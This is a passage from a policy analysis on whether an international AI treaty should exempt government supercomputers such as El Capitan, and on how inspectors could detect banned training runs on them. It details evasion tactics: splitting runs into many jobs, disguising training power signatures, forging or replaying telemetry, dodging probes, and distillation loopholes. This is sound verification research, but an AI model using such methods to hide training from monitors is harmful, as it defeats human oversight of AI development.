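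A third argument is that the exempt machines would add little to the computing power that inspectors would miss anyway. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can audit, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips. If each missing chip is counted as one H100, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan would add a little over a quarter to the missing computing power.

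The comparison makes the exemption look less risky than it is, because a government would have to house and power 300,000 chips in secret, while El Capitan is ready to use. If the exemption also covered Lux, Equinox and Solstice, the American machines alone would have more capacity than all the missing chips.

### The case against

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any site with enough capacity to break the agreement must be under control. Exempting a supercomputer openly violates that principle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends safeguards that make a forbidden run take over a hundred times as long. Limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents meets that standard, since a run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years on such a cluster and a day on El Capitan. If El Capitan were exempt, the government that owns it would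 avoid the delay.

A model's danger also does not depend on who trained it, so if the cap marks the point where training becomes dangerous, a national laboratory should respect it too. If the cap is low enough that the laboratory can safely exceed it, companies and other countries will ask why they are not allowed to do the same.

Unequal treatment could also discourage countries from signing. Under MIRI's limits, a university abroad would have to declare a cluster of 17 H100s, while Livermore ran the equivalent of 44,000 without monitoring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar inequality because it recognises five nuclear-weapon states. It has lasted more than half a century, but other members have complained about the inequality throughout.

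An exemption can also become the main way to do what the treaty was meant to limit. Scher and colleagues point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The United States then kept testing underground until 1992. El Capitan would be similarly tempting to exempt because foreign inspectors would find it the hardest of the three supercomputers to check.

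The commentary on MIRI's draft mentions phasing the rules in by size as a possible compromise. Sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring within 10 days, and those above 10,000 within another 30 days. That would give the laboratories up to 40 days to prepare. Negotiators could allow El Capitan longer, but each extra day is enough time for a training run at the cap.

### Exempting by owner or by name

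The simplest exemption would cover all government-owned supercomputers, or name Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, and nobody would have to inspect the machines. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for naming hardware, since it listed the warships that each country had to scrap.

An exemption based on ownership sets no limit on how much computing power can be exempt. A government that bought 3 percent of Colossus 2 would gain computing power equivalent to a second El Capitan. Ownership also reveals little about who uses a machine. AMD, for example, gets half the time on Lux.

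Some proposals come close to exempting government machines by accident. In the example pause in *Keep the Future Human*, the United States government asks companies to stop runs above 10^27 FLOP and register runs above 10^25. Read literally, this does not cover national laboratories. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into international coordination. If the domestic rules applied only to companies, negotiators might carry the gap into the treaty without noticing.

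A closed list of named machines is better, but a laboratory can upgrade a machine and keep its name. If Livermore had enough electricity to replace every chip in El Capitan with the type used in Lux, the machine's capacity would rise from 44,000 to about 112,000 H100-equivalents. The list should therefore record the type, number and serial numbers of each machine's chips, as Article V already requires for covered clusters. Each entry should also lapse when the laboratory retires the machine, so that Oak Ridge can't use Frontier's entry to exempt Discovery.

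Even a perfect list controls only how much hardware is exempt, not how it is used. States would update the chip register every 90 days. Between two updates, El Capitan could perform 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 90 times MIRI's cap, without anyone moving a chip.

### Exempting by declared use

An exemption could instead cover simulation, or scientific work in general, on any machine. This would fit the agreement's purpose of limiting AI without restricting physics. It would also treat all countries equally, since China could claim it for LineShine on the same terms as the United States could for Frontier.

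A forbidden run takes up so little of the machine's time that inspectors who sampled a few declared jobs at random would probably miss it. El Capitan needs about one day, or 0.27 percent of a year, to perform 10^24 FLOP, so Livermore could describe 99.7 percent of the machine's work truthfully and still train a model at the cap. For Frontier the figure is 99.2 percent.

Honest operators would also struggle to apply the categories. Many simulation programs now replace a slow part of the calculation with a small neural network trained on the simulation's own output. MIRI's draft defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning", or that takes actions, and Scher and colleagues admit that this may be too broad. A narrower definition would allow more science but encourage developers to describe a general-purpose model as part of a simulation,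 and the Genesis Mission already treats such models as scientific instruments.

The exemptions in Article IV handle this better because a developer has to apply for each activity in advance, and large runs stay under supervision. They are less useful for El Capitan because applying would require Livermore to reveal what it was training.

### Exempting by hardware

Some machines are poor at AI, and a treaty could exempt them by a property that inspectors can read from a data sheet. The obvious candidate is the ratio of a chip's 16-bit speed to its 64-bit speed. A chip designed for simulation is fast at 64-bit arithmetic, so negotiators might exempt machines whose chips have a ratio below a set limit.

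No cutoff works well. The ratio is 4 for Frontier's chips, 8 for El Capitan's and about 16 for Aurora's by nominal speed. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of its generation, has a ratio of 15. A cutoff high enough to exempt Aurora would therefore exempt any cluster of H100s, however large. A cutoff just above 8 would exempt Frontier, El Capitan and probably LineShine but exclude Aurora, even though El Capitan can train faster than Aurora.

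Switching off the low-precision modes would not be enough either, because models can also be trained in 64-bit arithmetic, though more slowly and with more memory. At the same utilisation as before, El Capitan would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight days and Frontier in about eleven.

Network bandwidth is no better as a test. Each Frontier node has 800 gigabits per second of bandwidth to the interconnect, 32 times the 25 gigabits per second in MIRI's definition of a cluster. Cutting it to that level would cripple the simulations the exemption is meant to protect.

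A relative definition has a different flaw. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts a machine as an AI supercomputer only if it has at least 1 percent of the leading machine's performance. Frontier has just over 1 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. If Meta's Hyperion site reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents, Frontier and Aurora will both fall below the threshold, although they will train as fast as they do now. This rule is reasonable for a dataset about trends, but in a treaty it would exempt existing machines when someone else built a large enough new one.

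### Limiting the size of jobs

A treaty could leave a machine unmonitored as long as no job on it exceeded a certain number of node-hours. Laboratories already record node-hours for every user, so the rule would need little new machinery. The number of node-hours that a training run needs is

node-hours = training FLOP ÷ (3,600 × accelerators per node × speed of each × utilisation)

The table uses the fast-end utilisation from earlier and counts only the nodes in use.

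| Machine | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 6,000 | 60,000 | 604,000 |
| Aurora | 2,800 | 28,000 | 276,000 |
| El Capitan | 2,400 | 24,000 | 236,000 |

El Capitan ordinarily limits a job to 4,096 nodes for 24 hours, which allows 98,000 node-hours, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. One job of that size stays below MIRI's training cap but is about four times the post-training limit, and three in a row would together exceed the training cap.

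A team can get around any limit on single jobs by splitting its training run, as Huginn's training on Frontier in 21 segments showed. If the limit were 2,400 node-hours per job on El Capitan, a team would need about a hundred jobs to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a short script could submit them all.

Negotiators could instead apply the limit to the total compute of each project's jobs. But the average proposal in a recent INCITE round asked for about a million node-hours, enough on Frontier for 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit low enough to prevent a forbidden run would therefore exclude many of the simulations that most need an exascale machine. A team could also divide its run between two projects to stay under the limit. Applying the limit only to AI projects would spare the simulations, but inspectors would then be relying again on what projects declare about their use.

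### Lifting the cluster cap but keeping the training cap

The remaining option is to let a listed machine be any size but hold every training run on it to the limits that apply elsewhere. Simulations could use the whole machine without special permission. Researchers could still train models the size of AuroraGPT, with approval. They would lose the largest projects, such as Argonne's 400-billion-parameter model, unless the coalition granted a carve-out. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 worked similarly. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their test sites and laboratories but agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons.

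Under this design, Livermore could train only what a foreign university could, which removes the privilege that other countries would resent most. Its loopholes come from what counts as one run. Article II sets the post-training limit for each run and gives no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. El Capitan can do 10^23 FLOP in under two and a half hours, so Livermore could legally improve an existing model ten times a day, starting each run from the last result. The limit should apply to all the training a model has received since the agreement took effect, on any machine.

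Developers could also move computation out of the training run by having a large model write the text that a smaller one learns from. *Keep the Future Human* would close this loophole by counting the large model's training towards the smaller model's total. Suppose Livermore spent 5 × 10^23 FLOP training a new model on text from GLM-5.2, which itself took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The new run alone would use half the cap, but the total under this rule would be about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than seven times the cap.

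That rule may be too strict, because a few pages of text from an existing model would put even a tiny new model over the limit. A milder version would count only the computation used to generate the text. Generating 30 trillion tokens with a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the milder version would still catch large-scale generation.

The harder problem is keeping the monitoring, because MIRI's draft requires it based on a machine's size. If negotiators lifted both the cluster cap and the monitoring, the laboratory's promise would be the only assurance that it was obeying the training cap, which El Capitan could exceed in a day. The exemption would have to lift the size limit for the machine but still let inspectors confirm that no run exceeded the training cap.

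## Checking that an exempted machine is not training a banned model

Inspectors with access to the machine room and the job records could probably catch a training run at the illustrative cap of 10^24 FLOP on Frontier or Aurora. On El Capitan, the checks most likely to catch one could also reveal details of nuclear weapons programs. Inspectors would have to watch all three machines almost constantly, because a run at the cap takes only one to three days at full speed.

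### Public records and job logs

The least intrusive check is to read what the laboratories publish. The Energy Department announces the large awards of time on Frontier and Aurora, and most project teams publish their results. A run of 10^26 FLOP would show up in these records because it would displace Frontier's users for months.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, is smaller than the average INCITE project. INCITE and ALCC together leave at least 10 percent of the machine's time for other uses. That is about 8.6 million node-hours a year, enough for 14 such runs.

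Inspectors could also ask whether a declared use is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to have used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulation. This check is much weaker at a national laboratory, where enormous weather simulations are normal.

Job logs are more useful because an inspector can use them to work out the most training a project could have done. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (Karimi, Maiterth and colleagues, 2024) reports that Frontier's scheduler records the project, number of nodes, start time and end time of every job. An El Capitan node at its full 16-bit peak does 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP an hour, so a project that used fewer than 71,000 node-hours cannot have reached 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The threshold is about 35,000 node-hours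 for FP8 on El Capitan and 181,000 for 16-bit on Frontier.

Inspectors could clear most jobs immediately by their size and length. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in one month. About 85 percent used a single node, and none lasted longer than 48 hours. Inspectors would still have to add up the computing used by projects that shared staff or files, since a team could split a training run between them.

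A long training run would appear in the logs as a chain of similar jobs, as Huginn's 21 segments did. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) found that Frontier's jobs cluster strongly around certain sizes and durations, which gives inspectors a baseline for spotting unusual ones. But a long climate simulation also runs as a chain of similar jobs, each starting from the saved state of the one before.

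The logs often don't show what a program does. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) points out that many record only a program's name, which may be as uninformative as "a.out". Job scripts contain more information. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* (2025) extracted the main software and loaded modules from the scripts of 1.5 million jobs to predict their power use. An inspector could search scripts for AI software in the same way, but would also find plenty of permitted scientific AI. The laboratory also controls its own logs, so they are good evidence against a dishonest user but not against a dishonest government.

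### Power measurements

A site's electricity meter can't distinguish training from simulation, but measurements inside the machine are more informative. Sensors on each Frontier node already record CPU and GPU power every two seconds, and Karimi and colleagues combined 15-second averages of these readings with the job records. An inspector could use the same data to look for nodes that drew a lot of power while the job records listed them as idle.

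Several experiments suggest that such data can also reveal what kind of program is running. Copos and Peisert tried to recognise scientific programs from the electric current flowing into a rack. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, tried to distinguish types of neural network using GPU readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Two more recent experiments looked specifically for AI training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped their own probe around a GPU's power cables.

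| Experiment | Data | Best result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | 12 benchmark programs on a 36-node rack | 97% precision, 95% recall | No AI training; weaker when programs ran side by side |
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs, 26 types of neural network | 93% accuracy | No simulations |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU | 98.2% accuracy | At most 8 GPUs; only 65 scientific computing runs |
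| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings, 17 language models, 25 non-AI programs | 97% accuracy | One GPU |

(Precision is the share of identifications that were right, and recall is the share of a program's runs that the method found.)

The main sign of training is the step that updates the model's parameters, which other uses of a model lack. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, leaving the arithmetic units mostly idle, and their recordings show that power draw dips briefly during it.

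Both teams also tried to disguise training. Against the hardest disguises, which their detectors had not seen before, Rahman and Tajdari caught 43 to 87 percent and Gargiulo and Kulp caught 48 to 88 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the dip, which raised detection to at least 98 percent. Their disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a successful disguise would still give inspectors more time.

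These results may not carry over to the exascale machines. None of the experiments used AMD or Intel accelerators, and the 65 scientific runs are a small sample of the work done on Frontier. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), El Capitan's MI300A chips report a single power figure for CPU, GPU and memory combined, which would blur the pattern.

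False alarms would also be common. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of its samples of other work. If it wrongly flagged whole jobs at the same rate, a month like the one on Perlmutter would produce about 2,300 false alarms, or 350 if inspectors ignored single-node jobs. Many correct alarms would be for small training runs that the agreement allows, so inspectors would also need the node-hours to judge a run's size.

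Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator who controls the software can forge the GPU's own readings or replay old ones. An inspector's probe avoids this but requires access to the hardware. El Capitan's largest ordinary job uses 4,096 nodes, and if inspectors put probes on ten random nodes, there would be a 99 percent chance that the job was using at least one of them. For a run on 5 percent of the nodes, the same chance would require 90 probes, and the run would take about 18 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The operator could steer a secret job away from nodes with probes, so inspectors would have to move the probes without warning.

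### Network measurements

Network traffic provides further evidence. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several GPUs, partly because the GPUs must keep exchanging data. But the largest test used eight GPUs in one node, so the tests did not cover traffic between nodes. Welch, Singhal and colleagues (2026) have added readings from the Slingshot network cards to Omnistat, a monitoring tool already installed on Frontier, with little loss of speed.

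Training combines gradients from all copies of the model at regular intervals, whereas many simulations mostly exchange data between neighbouring regions. Network traffic patterns would therefore help inspectors choose which jobs to examine, but they would not prove that a job was training a model, because some simulations also need regular exchanges among all nodes.

### Counting operations in each number format

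The most direct check is to count the machine's arithmetic operations. Polo, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Omnistat*, showed Frontier's users how to count 64-, 32- and 16-bit operations separately, including the BF16 matrix operations that make up most of training. In an HPL test, the benchmark reported 617.5 trillion FLOP/s and Omnistat estimated 615.0 trillion. A GCD can track only eight counters at a time, so Omnistat counts some formats on half the GCDs and the others on the rest. The counters are off by default, but an agreement could require laboratories to turn them on for every job, which should slow programs by about 1 percent or less.

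These counters measure FLOP, the unit in which a training cap is set. They include recomputed work, so the count for a training run could be a third higher than the 6-operation rule gives. Inspectors would also have to count 32- and 64-bit operations, because a team could train in those formats, though more slowly.

Some legitimate work would produce very high operation counts. Aurora's three-hour HPL-MxP run took roughly 1.3 × 10^23 operations, nearly all of them in BF16. That is 13 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval for training. *Integrating Deep Learning in Domain Sciences at Exascale* (2020) describes scientific solvers that combine low and high precision in the same way. Scientific AI is even harder to tell apart from a banned model. Polo and colleagues used Omnistat to confirm that HydraGNN, a model for predicting the properties of materials, was training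 in BF16, as a language model would.

Inspectors could compare the BF16 counts with power readings. *Minos* (2026) found that grouping programs by performance counters gives different groups from grouping them by power use, so the power readings would not be redundant. A solver and a training run with similar BF16 counts might still have different power patterns.

The available counters vary by chip. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* notes that FLOP counters are unavailable on some of the company's accelerators, so inspectors would have to confirm that they work on the MI300A. Aurora would need an Intel equivalent. On Perlmutter, the counter for the matrix units does not distinguish between number formats.

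Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-resistant readings, signed data and monitoring software that the operator can't replace. Counters would need the same protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust on-chip security mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. Oak Ridge expects Frontier's successor in 2028, so these mechanisms might arrive too late for Frontier.

Ordinary AI use is also making training harder to pick out. Lockwood (2026) reported in *SC'26 recap* that users have begun running AI agents on supercomputers, often before the centres were ready, and that many centres now host AI models for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and ordinary use of a model may become harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two. In the earlier example of post-training a model the size of GLM-5.2, El Capitan would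 spend about two-thirds of the time generating text, which looks like normal use.

### Rerunning declared jobs

An inspector could pick a job from the log, obtain its program and input, and run it again. If the output and operation counts match the originals, the declared program could have produced them. A laboratory that trained a model while claiming to run a simulation would need convincing simulation results to show the inspector, and producing those would also take machine time.

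Long simulations save their state regularly, so an inspector could restart one from a random point and run it for ten minutes instead of repeating the whole job. A training run at the cap would take up about a seventh of El Capitan's available time in the week it happens, and twenty randomly timed checks that week would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Twenty checks a week for a year would take about 170 hours, or 2 percent of the machine's time, even if every job checked used the whole machine.

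Honest reruns would not always reproduce the original results exactly. Thousands of processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences grow in a turbulence or weather simulation. Inspectors would have to agree with scientists on how much difference to tolerate. Rerunning should provide strong evidence on an open machine, but Scher and colleagues propose the method without having tested it.

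### Resident inspectors

Resident inspectors could move probes, check chips against the register and ask for an unexpected job to stop. The practice has precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplements its visits with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

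A person standing beside Frontier can't see what it is computing, so resident inspectors would still need the logs and measurements. Inspectors would mainly help by making those records harder to fake and shortening the time between an alarm and a response. Resident inspection looks practical at Oak Ridge, although companies doing proprietary work would want their programs kept secret.

### What Article VII would require

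Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners of covered clusters to accept continuous on-site verification of how their chips are used. The coalition's technical body would choose the methods, which could include cameras, devices that let the coalition switch chips off remotely, and all the on-site checks described above.

The technical body could also restrict how the chips operate. It could reduce the bandwidth or increase the delay between chips, limit the rate of arithmetic or memory access, or limit numerical precision. Only the precision limit would affect simulation and training differently. The bandwidth limit works best at commercial data centres, where operators can often run a finished model over slow links but can't train a large one. On a science machine it would cripple simulations. A limit on the rate of arithmetic would slow simulation and training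 equally. At a tenth of its normal speed, El Capitan would need ten days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and every weapons simulation would take ten times as long.

For sites that matter to national security, Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might see this as unfair. If the technical body decides that no available method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off.

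### What a precision limit would cost

A precision limit would delay a violation but not prevent it, because El Capitan could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight days with 64-bit arithmetic.

A ban on 16-bit arithmetic would affect some scientific work more than others. Cankur and colleagues found that 44 percent of jobs on Perlmutter used only the ordinary 64-bit units and 6 percent used only the 32-bit ones. The ban would not affect these jobs. At least another 28 percent used the matrix units, but those units also handle 64-bit numbers, so it is unclear how many of the jobs depend on low precision. These are shares of jobs, not of computing time, and an exascale machine with more AI projects could have a different mix.

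Turning off the matrix units would slow scientific AI the most, and it would also slow solvers that use low precision. *A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) reports tests in which an Nvidia chip multiplied 16-bit matrices at about 100 trillion FLOP/s with these units on and at most 30 trillion with them off.

It's also uncertain how anyone would impose the limit. Operators can already cap a chip's power or clock speed, but that slows calculations in every format. Frontier's chips have no separate 16-bit part to remove, so the limit would have to be in firmware. AMD and Intel would have to show that firmware could disable some formats permanently, even if the owner tried to reverse the change.

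On an open machine, counting low-precision operations would be better than blocking them. Researchers could use BF16 freely up to an agreed total for each project, and explain their work to inspectors if they went over it. A hard limit makes more sense where inspectors can't read the counters.

### How often inspectors would have to look

The 90-day updates to the chip register in MIRI's draft come often enough to show that a laboratory has installed more chips, but far too rarely to catch a training run. The table shows how many FLOP of training each machine could do between checks at the fast end of its range.

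| Time between checks | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 week | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| 90 days | 3.2 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |

To stop a run before it reached 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would need to check El Capitan several times a day and have the power to halt a job within hours. If the machine could use only 64-bit arithmetic, a check every two or three days would be enough.

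Inspectors can still discover a training run after it has finished, if nobody can alter the records. An inspector who visits Frontier every three months could read three months of power data and find a suspicious job that lasted three days. The risk of discovery might deter a government that wanted to stay in the agreement. But the laboratory would already have the model, and copying it takes minutes. A government that had decided to leave the agreement would not care about being found out, so even continuous monitoring could only warn of its violation.

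START I is a precedent for sharing such records. As Scher and colleagues describe, the parties gave each other almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to read it. Oak Ridge could share its power and job data in a similar way.

### Inspecting a classified machine

El Capitan has no outside users who would notice if it were unavailable for a month, and a training run could fit within its normal allocations. Pankajakshan and colleagues reported that each of the three weapons laboratories gets 24 days of the whole machine every six months for long-running projects. One laboratory could use that time for about 24 runs at the cap, or for two runs of 10^25 FLOP.

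Foreign inspectors could not rerun weapons simulations, because they would need the programs and inputs. Detailed power measurements are risky too, because a sensor that can distinguish training from simulation may also reveal which simulation is running, as Copos and Peisert's experiment suggests. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the design of neural networks from a chip's physical emissions. Livermore would have good reason to fear that similar recordings could reveal something about warhead design.

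Measuring only at the perimeter would reveal very little about what El Capitan is running. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but not enter the factories. At El Capitan, they could measure the electricity and cooling for the whole building, but any large job uses a lot of both, and Copos and Peisert's method became less accurate even when a few programs shared one rack. Watching what leaves the building wouldn't help much either, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

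Automated checks are more promising. A sealed device inside the machine room could analyse power and operation counts, then report only whether it had detected too much training. Livermore would have to be sure that the device could not leak anything else, and the inspectors would have to be sure that Livermore could not make it report a false result. Both sides could calibrate it on Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified counterpart, using known training runs and unclassified simulations. The published classifiers are only a starting point, because their developers tested them on other chips and at a far smaller scale. China could ask for the same treatment for OceanLight and Tianhe-3.

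The remaining option is to leave El Capitan unmonitored and accept the risk that it trains a banned model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would exclude hardware from monitoring if it is incapable of large training runs, but El Capitan is clearly capable of them. Other states would have to assume that it might carry out up to 370 training runs at the cap in a year. They would at least know the size of the risk, as long as inspectors could count the chips and watch deliveries. They might also demand an equal unmonitored capacity for themselves.

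A precision limit would reduce that risk without revealing anything about the weapons programs, most of which need 64-bit arithmetic. If El Capitan's low-precision modes were permanently off, and inspectors could confirm it, the machine's capacity would fall from 370 training runs a year at the cap to about 46. But Livermore would have to give up most of the AI training it plans for the machine.
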